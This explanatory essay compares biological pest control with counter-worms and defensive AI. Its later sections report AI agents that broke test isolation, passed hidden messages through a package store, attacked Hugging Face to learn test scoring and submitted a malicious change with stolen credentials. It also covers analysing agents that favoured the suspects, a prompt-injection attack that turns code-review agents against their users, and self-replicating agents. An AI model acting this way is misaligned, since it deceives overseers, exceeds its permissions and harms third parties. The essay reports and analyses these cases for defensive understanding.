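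Waiting for local enemies to deal with a pest seldom works either. Wright and Au examined the eight most damaging insects to have invaded Hawaii since 2005 and found that only two had picked up any parasites already living there. In one of those two cases, the parasite had little effect.

Hinz and colleagues have identified several past successes that would probably not be approved under today's rules. That doesn't prove the rules are wrong, since a release can succeed and still have been a bad gamble. But a regulator who counts only the damage from approved releases will overlook the benefits lost by rejecting useful agents. In *Weighing consequences of action and inaction in invasive insect management*, Abram, Franklin and colleagues similarly criticize risk assessments that leave out what the pest will do if nobody acts.

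Heimpel and several colleagues propose a remedy in *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions*. They measure both benefits and risks in terms of native biodiversity. Their model includes the control agent, the pest, the native species that would gain from control of the pest, and the native species the agent might attack. It suits the wiliwili case well because both the benefits and the risks involved native species. It is less useful when farmers would gain and native insects would lose, because there is no agreed way to compare crop gains with insect losses.

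There is still a good argument for making approval harder than refusal, because a regulator can reconsider a refusal later but usually can't reverse a release. The argument weakens when the pest is about to wipe out a native species, because the harm from delay is then irreversible too.

Better monitoring would improve both kinds of decision, but Heimpel and Wright say the United States does too little of it. Money is easier to find while a pest is still causing trouble than after it is under control. New Zealand pays for years of follow-up, including national surveys for attacks on non-target species. Paynter says these surveys have found no major damage to crops or native species, only occasional minor attacks that showed researchers where their tests needed improving.

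### Removing the mongoose

A released animal is easiest to remove if it is large, slow to breed and confined to an island. The mongoose meets the last condition and partly meets the others. Before 2024, people had eradicated it from nine islands. The largest of these with a long-established population was Fajou, in Guadeloupe, which covers about one square kilometre.

Amami Oshima, in Japan, covers 712 square kilometres of steep forest. The Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024) describes how mongoose removal there began and nearly stalled. Local governments started catching mongooses in 1993 because the animals were damaging crops and livestock. From 2000 the national and prefectural governments paid people for each mongoose they caught. Hunters removed many, but they set their traps along roads. Each mongoose uses only a small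 area, so those in the forest interior were safe. Hunters paid by bounty also earn less as the animals become scarce, which is when eradication needs the most effort.

In 2005 the government replaced the bounty hunters with a professional team, the Amami Mongoose Busters. They set more than 30,000 traps across almost the whole island, along with over 300 automatic cameras. Too many native spiny rats died in the traps, so the team designed a longer trap that caught fewer of them. From 2008 they also used dogs that could follow a mongoose to its burrow.

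The ministry's booklet on the project records more than two million trap-days (one trap set for one day) in every financial year from 2008 to 2020, a total of at least 26 million. By 2018 trappers had caught over 32,000 mongooses, more than three times the island's peak population, because the survivors kept breeding. Between April 2017 and March 2019, over four million trap-days caught only one mongoose.

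One of the last groups lived on a roadside slope under nets that stop falling rocks. The nets got in the way of traps and dogs, so in 2017 and 2018 the team put out poisoned bait there, a method Japan had never used against mongooses. The team caught the last known animal in April 2018, about 39 years after the release.

The ministry then waited six years before declaring success, because mongooses could remain on the island even if the traps caught none. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some mongooses remain, and that a year of searching would detect them 60 percent of the time. After one year without a sighting, the chance that any remain falls to 29 percent, and after five years it falls to 1 percent. Scientists applied two more elaborate models to the real trapping, camera and dog records, and estimated the probability of eradication at 99.7 and 98.9 percent.

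Such estimates depend on how likely the search was to find a survivor, and that chance would have been much lower under the nets than elsewhere. But the dogs and their handlers walked another 14,789 kilometres between 2018 and 2023 without finding a mongoose, and native animals have been recovering. Surveys have recorded more Amami rabbits, spiny rats and frogs, and the 2024 count of the Amami thrush was the highest since the census began in 1994.

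Mongooses still live on Okinawa and could reach the island in cargo, so the ministry keeps cameras and dogs in place and has a plan for removing any that arrive. Stray cats are now the most dangerous predator in the forest.

The eradication on Amami Oshima shows that people can remove mongooses from a large island, but other places may struggle to repeat it. The ministry counts at least 76 islands with mongooses, and few of their governments could pay a professional team for two decades. This approach won't work for most insects. Mexico eradicated the cactus moth from two islands soon after it arrived, but trapping can't remove a well-established parasitic wasp from a continent.

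### Containing the cane toad

Nobody has a realistic plan to remove cane toads from mainland Australia. Volunteers have collected large numbers by hand, but the toads still crossed into Western Australia in 2009. Small, isolated groups are easier to remove. In Sydney, far south of the toad's main range, a local campaign eliminated a population that had started to breed.

Researchers have also found a way to trap cane toad tadpoles. The tadpoles eat the eggs of other cane toads and find the eggs by the scent of their poison, so traps baited with that poison catch them and very few native tadpoles. Trapping can clear a pond of toad tadpoles, but adults from elsewhere can lay more eggs in it.

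The most ambitious proposal is a barrier on the dry coast between the Kimberley and Pilbara regions of Western Australia. Toads have to reach water regularly in the dry season, and much of the water there is supplied for cattle. If landholders sealed enough of these water points, the toads would face a gap too wide to cross. Experiments in dry cattle country support the idea, because toad numbers fell sharply where researchers fenced off farm dams. But the barrier would have to work every year, including very wet ones, and a few toads hidden on a truck could get past it. The scheme was still at the planning stage in 2025.

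Other biologists accept that the toads will come, so they try to prepare the predators. An animal that eats something and then feels sick will often avoid that food for the rest of its life. A monitor lizard that eats a large toad dies before it can learn to avoid them, but a small toad may only make it ill. The largest toads often arrive first, so the first toad a lizard eats is usually big enough to kill it.

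Georgia Ward-Fear, Rick Shine and their colleagues worked with Indigenous rangers in the Kimberley to expose wild yellow-spotted monitors to small cane toads before large ones arrived. They trained the lizards by offering them small toads just before the invasion reached one floodplain. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with one of the 31 untrained lizards. In a larger trial published in 2024, the group released eggs, tadpoles and young toads ahead of the invasion front. Monitors nearly disappeared from the untreated areas but persisted in the treated ones.

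These are good results for a cheap method, and the method may not need repeating, because toads that breed locally produce small toads from which the next generation of lizards can learn. It won't help species that can't learn to avoid toads or that die from even a small dose of toxin, and it doesn't reduce the number of toads.

Training northern quolls has been harder. Captive quolls learned to avoid toads after eating toad meat laced with a drug that made them sick, and they survived better after release than untrained ones. But when researchers trained quolls from an island refuge and released them on the mainland, dingoes killed many of them. The quolls had lost much of their fear of predators after only 13 generations on the island without dingoes.

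### Walls and zoos

Hawaii cannot remove the wolfsnail either, so conservationists use walls to keep it away from some of the last tree snails. In 1991 a scientist collected the last 11 known individuals of *Achatinella fuscobasis*, a tree snail from Oahu, and a breeding programme eventually increased their number to more than a thousand (Parolari, 2026, *En 1991, un científico recogió los últimos 11 caracoles de una especie*). According to ECOticias' *A Hawaiian tree snail vanished from the wild* (2026), 50 of their descendants went back to the forest after 33 years, behind walls that keep predators out.

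A walled enclosure can keep a species alive in something like its natural habitat, but it protects only the ground inside and can't return the species to the rest of the island. Someone has to maintain the wall for as long as there are wolfsnails outside. Such barriers fail easily, and wolfsnails entered the fenced plot on Moorea twice.

As the wolfsnail spread, biologists took the last individuals of 15 *Partula* species into captivity, according to The Wildlife Society's *Watch once extinct reintroduced snails glow with hope*. Zoos in several countries bred them. According to Island Biodiversity's *The current status of Partula snails*, there is "no realistic prospect" of eliminating the wolfsnail, so the aim is for *Partula* and the wolfsnail to coexist. This seemed hopeless in the 1990s but is more plausible now that wolfsnails have become scarce.

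Zoos have returned almost 40,000 snails to French Polynesia in about ten years. ZSL's *7,000 'glow-in-the-dark' snails return to island homes* (2025) reports that the largest release was in 2025, when nearly 7,000 snails went to four islands. Staff put a dot of ultraviolet paint on each shell, which makes the snails easier to find and to distinguish from any born in the wild. Another 500 went to Tahiti in September 2026, according to Bassi's *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (2026).

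The number released matters less than whether the snails breed. In 2024 a team that included Justin Gerlach, of the University of Cambridge, found adult *Partula tohiveana* that had been born on Moorea, the first in 40 years. The IUCN then moved the species from "extinct in the wild" to "critically endangered". A year later, Good News Post's *Over 7,000 'Glow-in-the-Dark' Snails Return to Island Homes* reported a wild-born *P. tohiveana* outside the original release area. This is progress, but only one species has recovered this far after a decade of releases, and a new surge of wolfsnails or the arrival of more flatworms could undo its recovery.

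The programme can also reintroduce only species that are still alive in captivity, so finding a way to remove every wolfsnail would not restore those that have died out. Island Biodiversity lists 35 *Partula* species across the Pacific as extinct, though the wolfsnail did not cause all of these extinctions. *Partula turgida*, from Raiatea, survived the wolfsnail's invasion only in captivity, and the last one died of a parasitic infection at London Zoo in 1996.

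## Computer programs released to remove computer worms

A computer program that copies itself is nearly as hard to recall as a wolfsnail breeding in the wild. A worm is one such program. It enters a computer through a software flaw and uses that computer to search for others with the same flaw. Long before companies used AI for defence, programmers released worms to remove other worms. These counter-worms are the closest thing in computing to an imported predator. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) uses ecologists' terms, calling the beneficial worm the "predator" and the malicious one the "prey".

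The terms of biological control fit these programs only loosely. Vedalia beetles starve when the scale insects run out, but a counter-worm can keep spreading after its target is gone, because it needs only vulnerable computers, whether or not the other worm has infected them.

The argument for counter-worms is that many owners never repair their computers. Donelan told network operators in *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks* that phone calls, emails and press coverage had little effect on whether owners made repairs.

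### Welchia against Blaster

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and released a patch to fix it. Many computer owners had not installed the patch by 11 August, when the Blaster worm began spreading through the flaw. Blaster infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week, slowed networks and made computers restart. Its planned attack on a Microsoft website did no damage.

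Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* describes how it deleted Blaster from any computer it entered, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. According to the network equipment maker Cisco, Welchia deleted itself once a computer's clock reached 1 January 2004.

The day after Welchia appeared, it disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, and passengers at Vancouver airport queued to check in by hand. In Kentucky it affected hundreds or perhaps thousands of state computers, including some that handled food stamps and child support. It also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003) describes this as the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines.

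In September the US government was briefly unable to issue visas because Welchia had led to an outage in its system for checking applicants. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quotes an internal message attributing the outage to a virus found in the system. A State Department spokeswoman later said that Welchia had never reached the system and that the department had cut it off for nine hours as a precaution, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

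The US Navy's antivirus software had blocked Blaster but did not detect Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia infected thousands of the Navy's computers and slowed web services on 50,000 almost to a halt. The Navy had tested Microsoft's patch for about a month and was preparing to install it that week.

### Which worm did more damage

Welchia was probably worse for networks than Blaster. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, call it "far more disruptive to the network than Blaster", because Blaster searched for new computers slowly while Welchia flooded local networks with search traffic. One operator wrote on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2004) that Welchia had accounted for about half of all incoming traffic flows, and that its traffic disappeared when the worm expired. Donelan explains that some networks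 suffered much more than others because Welchia searched mainly among nearby addresses and certain chosen ranges.

Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* gives another explanation, that too many computers were downloading the patch at once. These downloads may have contributed, but Cisco and the operators who dealt with the traffic describe floods of search messages. One operator's equipment kept failing until the company blocked those messages.

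Welchia harmed a Navy network that Blaster had not touched, but this doesn't show which worm would have done more damage there without antivirus software. The worms' total costs are also hard to compare. Nineteen research universities spent an average of $299,579 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants, but there is no matching figure for Welchia.

There is little evidence that Welchia suppressed Blaster. Blaster's activity began to fall within about eight hours of the outbreak, then halved roughly every 12 hours for four days as people patched or disconnected their computers. Most of that decline came before Welchia existed, much as the giant African snail declined on several islands before the wolfsnail arrived. Welchia must have removed some copies of Blaster and closed the flaw on some computers, but a year later monitors still detected Blaster searching from as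 many as 500 addresses an hour, compared with nearly 15,000 at its peak.

In InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec warns that Welchia was also stopping administrators from removing Blaster, and that it could use a second flaw to enter computers already patched against Blaster. Weaver and Ellis add that it left a back door for intruders. They suspect that the patch it installed was meant mainly to keep rivals out.

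The expiry date limited the damage from the first version, but someone soon released another. In February 2004, Ullrich reported in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* that the new version was circulating and could exploit more flaws than the original.

### Hajime against Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices by trying manufacturers' default passwords. In 2016 attackers used the infected devices to flood websites and internet companies with traffic. Researchers discovered a rival worm, Hajime, that October. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that Hajime tried the same passwords as Mirai and two more, then blocked several routes that other worms used to get in. About every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author, which began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker with good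 intentions.

Unlike Welchia, Hajime has no known list of victims. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) tracked it from December 2016 and found that nobody had used it for an attack. They counted about 95,000 active devices at its peak, while Securelist's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* estimated almost 300,000 in 2017.

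While Hajime was on a device, Mirai could not infect it through the routes Hajime blocked, but this protection was usually brief. Hajime made its changes only in the device's temporary memory, so a restart erased them and left the device open to whichever worm found it next. Herwig and colleagues found that a typical infection lasted about five hours. Hajime probably kept Mirai off some devices for some of the time, but neither Herwig's team nor Symantec measured how much it reduced Mirai's numbers or attacks.

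Hajime's good record also depended on its author, who could send new code to every infected device and could just as easily have turned the worm into an attacking botnet. After researchers published a list of bugs in the worm, the author fixed them all. In March 2018 the author released an update that let Hajime infect another make of router, and the number of active devices almost immediately doubled. That single update widened Hajime's host range, a change that may take a biological control agent many generations.

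Some other programs dealt with insecure devices more drastically. According to Symantec, BrickerBot deleted critical files to take the devices offline. This kept them out of Mirai's botnet, but their owners could no longer use them.

### What the models find

A worm that is already spreading has a head start on any counter-worm released in response. Weaver and Ellis simulated a worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers, then released an equally fast counter-worm from one computer. When the first worm had already infected 30 computers (0.01 percent), the counter-worm typically protected less than 3 percent of the computers. When 0.1 percent or more were infected, the counter-worm made almost no difference.

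A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. B is the number of computers with the malicious worm, W the number with the counter-worm, S the number still open to both, and β the rate at which each copy finds new computers:

dB/dt = βBS

dW/dt = βWS

Both worms always grow by the same proportion, so the ratio between the numbers of computers they hold never changes. If the malicious worm has 30 computers when the counter-worm has one, the counter-worm ends up with about one in 31, or 3 percent. If they start at the same time with one computer each, the counter-worm ends up with half.

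At the speed in the simulation, the number of computers infected by the malicious worm would double about every 50 seconds and reach 30 in roughly four minutes. Only an automatic system could respond that quickly, but automatic systems make mistakes. The best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, according to Weaver and Ellis. A system that released a counter-worm at every alarm would regularly release one when there was no outbreak.

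These results assume that neither worm can take a computer from the other. This is often realistic, because attackers commonly close the flaw after getting in, to keep rivals out. Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in rotten apples*, modelled a more favourable case, in which the counter-worm can enter infected devices. It first waits and prompts the owner to install an update. If the owner doesn't install it in time, the counter-worm becomes active, spreads to other devices and then installs the update itself.

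Making a counter-worm wait before it activates gives the device's owner time to respond, but can keep it from spreading far enough to work. If owners respond at rate γ and the counter-worm activates at rate ε, a waiting copy activates before the owner responds with probability ε/(ε + γ). When owners respond ten times as fast as the counter-worm activates, only one copy in 11 spreads. The devices the counter-worm reaches get their updates, but it may die out before reaching the rest.

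In the simulations, the counter-worm could destroy the botnet easily if every device could contact every other. In a network with random connections, it succeeded only if it activated quickly enough relative to the owners' response. In a third network, where the number of connections per device followed a steep power law, more than 20 percent of devices stayed infected however quickly the counter-worm activated. The exact figure may not apply to real networks, which the researchers did not model. If owners responded very slowly, the malicious worm could infect nearly every device for a time, even if the counter-worm later removed it.

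Their model leaves out the traffic that both worms generate. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* includes it, and judges defences by the number of computers protected, the total bandwidth used and the peak rate of searching. A counter-worm can do well on one measure and badly on another. Weaver and Ellis argue that a counter-worm released alongside Slammer, a very fast worm of 2003, would have disrupted the internet as much as Slammer did until the counter-worm stopped spreading. A version slowed down to spare the network would have reached vulnerable computers too late.

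*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests using such defences inside networks that a company or government agency owns, which would avoid many of the legal problems. Weaver and Ellis reply that an owner with access to the computers can instead install software that delivers patches directly. That seems right for an office network, but it does not help with a forgotten camera whose updates nobody manages. Household devices are therefore the strongest case for using a counter-worm.

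### Deleting PlugX under a warrant

In January 2025 the US government announced that it had removed a version of PlugX, a malicious program, from thousands of computers without releasing anything that copied itself. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used this version since at least 2014 to control computers and steal information. Sekoia.io, a French security company, found a way to delete the program by sending infected computers a command.

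The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the American part of an operation, led by French police and Sekoia.io, to delete the PlugX malware. The FBI first tested that the deletion commands worked, did not affect a computer's legitimate functions and did not collect its contents. From August 2024 it obtained nine warrants, and it deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

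Like a highly specialized biocontrol agent that cannot breed, the command acted only on PlugX and reached a computer only when somebody sent it there. The operation clearly removed PlugX from those computers, although the announcement does not report how many were later reinfected. It mentions no damage, but the FBI was judging its own work. The FBI entered people's computers without asking them. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI did not warn owners because the hackers might have changed the malware. It notified them afterwards through their internet providers.

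Shutting down malware remotely does not always eliminate it. In late 2023 someone disabled Mozi, a botnet of household devices, by sending it a shutdown program. Nearly two years later, infected devices were still spreading Mozi.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help its software detect a new kind of attack. The update contained an error that crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, close to the 8 million that Microsoft said its removal tool had cleaned of Blaster in January 2004.

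Computers that kept crashing could not receive the corrected update, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. CrowdStrike found in its own review that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty file through, and that it had not tried the update on a small group of customers first.

CrowdStrike's software has blocked attacks for years, and a fair assessment would weigh that benefit, which is hard to measure, against the harm from one bad update. In 78 minutes, the update did far more damage than it could plausibly have prevented.

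### Self-copying and wide deployment

Most of Welchia's harm came from self-copying. Its search traffic clogged networks, it entered computers whose owners had never chosen to install it, and nobody could withdraw it. Hajime also copied itself onto devices without permission, but it did not cause the same disruption. Welchia's forced restarts were not a result of self-copying, since any program that installs patches on many computers without asking could restart one at a bad moment.

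The CrowdStrike update caused its damage without copying itself. It went only to computers whose owners had installed the company's software, but millions of them received the same error within minutes. Weaver and Ellis had recommended central patching partly because it can reach computers faster than any worm, since it does not have to search for them, but a faulty patch spreads just as fast. The wolfsnail, by contrast, took decades to reach all its islands, which gave officials time to learn from Hawaii, though they did not use it.

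One safeguard is to release an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. But computers that get an update later stay vulnerable for longer. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived, and one of its officers told Route Fifty that he wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. A long trial makes sense while nobody is exploiting a flaw, but Blaster had been spreading through the flaw Microsoft patched for a week before Welchia arrived.

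## Defensive AI systems

People who wrote counter-worms wanted software to fix security flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, without waiting for each computer's owner to act. Companies now give much of that work to AI. A defensive AI system is one that people deploy to find, block, repair or investigate harmful software, attackers or other AI systems. Some are filters that only block suspicious requests. Others are AI agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools.

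### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested such systems in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, though any single system may have found and patched far fewer. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA then paid finalists to search important software outside the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

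Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the jump to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the formal security notice for that release has only 41 entries, because Mozilla grouped many bugs together. Neither number measures how many attacks the fixes prevented.

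Repairs have gone much more slowly where volunteers have to make them. Anthropic used the same model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 apparently serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies repairing their own code were quicker, using another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

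Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic withheld details because attackers could use them before the repairs were ready. This is sensible, but it makes the totals hard to check.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws and listed 2,736 of them. The ledger marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, although a separate Anthropic dashboard showed 421 repairs. Withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a real flaw, so comparing the two ledger figures probably understates the model's accuracy. Even so, they seem inconsistent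 with Anthropic's estimate that over 90 percent of the findings it had checked were real.

AI has clearly made software flaws much easier to find. The public benefit is harder to measure because it depends on people checking the reports, writing patches and installing them.

### The case for a digital immune system

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls for a "digital immune system" that would protect much more than software. The United States has tried to contain dangerous AI by restricting chip exports and relying on developers' safeguards, but Nouri argues that neither can keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy and easy to repurpose. China is building its own chips, and people can adapt openly available models to do harm.

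Nouri therefore wants AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and act on anything unusual, sometimes before a person has noticed. Banks already use such systems to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them to catch phishing. He would extend them to power grids and to laboratories that make DNA to order, where a system could stop production if an order contained a toxin gene.

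Speed is a strong argument for letting a defensive system act without waiting for a person, because an AI-run attack, like a worm, could move faster than a security team. But such a system also acts on its false alarms. Suppose it checks a million actions a day, of which ten are malicious. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For a bank, a false alarm means a declined payment and perhaps a phone call, but a system that disconnected part of a power grid at every alarm could cause blackouts.

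Nouri asks for purpose-built systems, the equivalent of specialist species in biology, and doubts that off-the-shelf chatbots could defend a grid. Much of the work since then has focused on general-purpose models instead, because they proved very good at finding flaws. Nouri also wants engineers to harden the defensive systems against tampering, since they will be deep inside critical infrastructure.

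### Defenders that reproduce

In 2026, readers of an online forum discussed whether defensive AI systems should copy themselves, an idea Nouri doesn't suggest. They were responding to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March post about AI agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, set such an agent's character and aims. The underlying model can stay with the company that hosts it, so to reproduce, the agent only has to copy the files to another server and start the program there.

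The post describes how these AI agents might evolve. They can edit their own files, so a copy may differ from its parent, and the versions that spread best will become the most common. Unlike a computer worm, an AI agent can also work out how to get around obstacles. The post warns that this might happen soon but does not report an outbreak. It predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, not a catastrophe.

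One reader saw some good news in this. If anyone can start a self-copying AI agent, then people could release friendly ones as an immune system. The post's author had three objections:

- The body recognises its own immune cells and supports them, but the internet would not do the same for a friendly AI agent.
- Hostile AI agents could put all their effort into spreading, while the friendly ones would also have a job to do, so the hostile ones would probably outcompete them.
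- The friendly ones might mutate and become harmful, as immune cells do in leukaemia.

Another reader replied that people could provide the missing support by giving the defenders money and computing power and cutting off the attackers' supply.

This is a good answer to the first two objections if people can tell the two sides apart, which may be difficult. According to a further comment, a defender usually can't read another AI agent's files and has to judge the agent by its behaviour. Renting new servers and opening accounts automatically are suspicious, but ordinary automated businesses do both. Attackers might also switch to another model provider or collect money in cryptocurrency.

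The reply does not deal with mutation. A defender that had started to do harm would keep its funding until somebody noticed. The author suggested giving each defender a signed credential that expired after a fixed time, when the defender would shut itself down. Welchia's expiry date worked, but a mutated AI agent might have lost the instruction to stop, so companies that host models and servers would have to refuse service to anything without a valid credential. Letting defenders reproduce at all seemed to the author, at first glance, a bad idea.

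Another commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* warned against suppressing hostile AI agents without eliminating them, because the survivors would be the most resistant, as with bacteria and antibiotics. Japan's mongoose bounty hunters had a milder version of this problem because they trapped only along roads.

### Turning the defender against its user

In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, showed that attackers could take over AI agents during a security review. Programmers can ask an AI agent to check whether someone else's code is safe to use. In the demonstration, the check led the agent to run the attacker's program on the programmer's computer.

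The attack worked on Anthropic and OpenAI products running in a mode that let them approve their own commands. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, it worked unchanged on three Claude models and GPT-5.5. The general weakness is that a language model cannot reliably tell the material it is examining from the instructions it should follow.

The AI Now Institute concludes that developers can't fix this within the model and advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence. It doesn't think asking a person to approve each step is enough, because people under time pressure get tired of the requests and approve them without checking properly. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told ITPro that the finding should not rule out defensive AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded by the time the article was published.

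The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a careful organisation. It is a very good reason not to let an AI agent read untrusted code on a computer that matters while it can approve its own commands. It does not fully support the advice to avoid AI agents throughout cyber defence. An attacker who took over an agent on an isolated machine, with nothing worth stealing and no way to reach anything else, could do much less damage, though somebody might still act on a false report from the agent.

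### Taking the suspects' side

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which could not be solved by the permitted method. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

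Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read it all, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the AI agents they were reading about.

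In one case, an AI agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the analysis might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board the attackers were using to coordinate.

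One of the analysing AI agents also missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR saw no sign that any of them had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the AI agents in the attack.

In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treats this as a real test of the hope that people can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and thinks the hope "came up short". METR is less pessimistic, saying that different prompts could have reduced many of the problems and that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

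Both have a point, but Albergotti's conclusion is too broad. The AI agents were analysing an attack that was already over, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether AI can stop one. The agents did help three people get through a huge amount of material, and the investigators found some of the errors. But the errors leaned in the suspects' favour, which is worrying because a consistent bias does not cancel out over 1,300 transcripts, as random mistakes tend to.

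A narrower defence, such as filters that block hacking requests, might have done better. OpenAI normally runs GPT-5.6 Sol with such filters but had turned them off for the test. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But they also hindered the investigators, who were not their intended target, until OpenAI gave the investigators access without the filters.

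### Hurried patches

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Some security experts suspected that AI was indirectly responsible, because it had found so many flaws that companies were issuing patches faster than they could test them.

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft had dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without the full testing cycle. They also change software that many other programs depend on.

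Only one of the outages has a direct link to this kind of patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites, in which AI had recently helped find serious flaws. The NSA had said only that the network went down during routine maintenance. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not involved. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) adds that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or that the outages were linked. Hurried patching may well have contributed to some of the others, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them.

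Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now an investor, accepts that patching on this scale can cause problems, but she said in the same Reuters story that AI still helps defenders more than attackers. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck suggests deciding which flaws need attention first, which would partly address those problems. Security researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. An organisation could patch those immediately and test the other patches for longer, which would reduce the risk from faulty patches. However, attackers may start using another flaw at any time, and the 1.4 percent figure may be low partly because people patch quickly.

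### Breadth of permitted action

The harm a released organism did depended largely on how widely it fed, whether it reproduced, what it could live on without the pest, whether anyone could remove it, and how closely the tests matched field conditions. Applying these factors to defensive AI is an inference that Nouri, METR, Anthropic and the AI Now Institute do not make.

The nearest equivalent of a host range is the set of things an AI system can do without anyone's approval. The systems in DARPA's contest had a narrow range because they could only examine the code they were given and submit reports and patches. AI agents can have a much wider range. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the best agents carry out long sequences of actions, use outside services, keep memories between sessions and work with other AI agents.

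An operator can change an AI agent's range by changing its permissions, so the same model could be a specialist at one company and a generalist at another. This is an advantage over biological control, because an animal's diet is part of its biology, and nobody could have changed the wolfsnail's diet to exclude *Partula*.

Permissions can still be a poor guide to what an AI agent will manage to do. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had permission to install software packages from an internal store. Nobody intended the store to carry messages, but the agents found they could leave notes in it and used it as a message board. The people who tested the thistle weevil made a similar mistake when they relied on its preferences to limit the damage.

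### Copying and resources

Mozilla, DARPA's contestants and METR all ran their defensive AI systems on computers they had chosen, which avoids most of what made Welchia harmful. But wide deployment is still a risk, and it was enough for CrowdStrike's faulty update to crash millions of computers. Buying AI agents from different companies may not spread that risk, because the attack in the AI Now Institute's demonstration worked on two companies' products.

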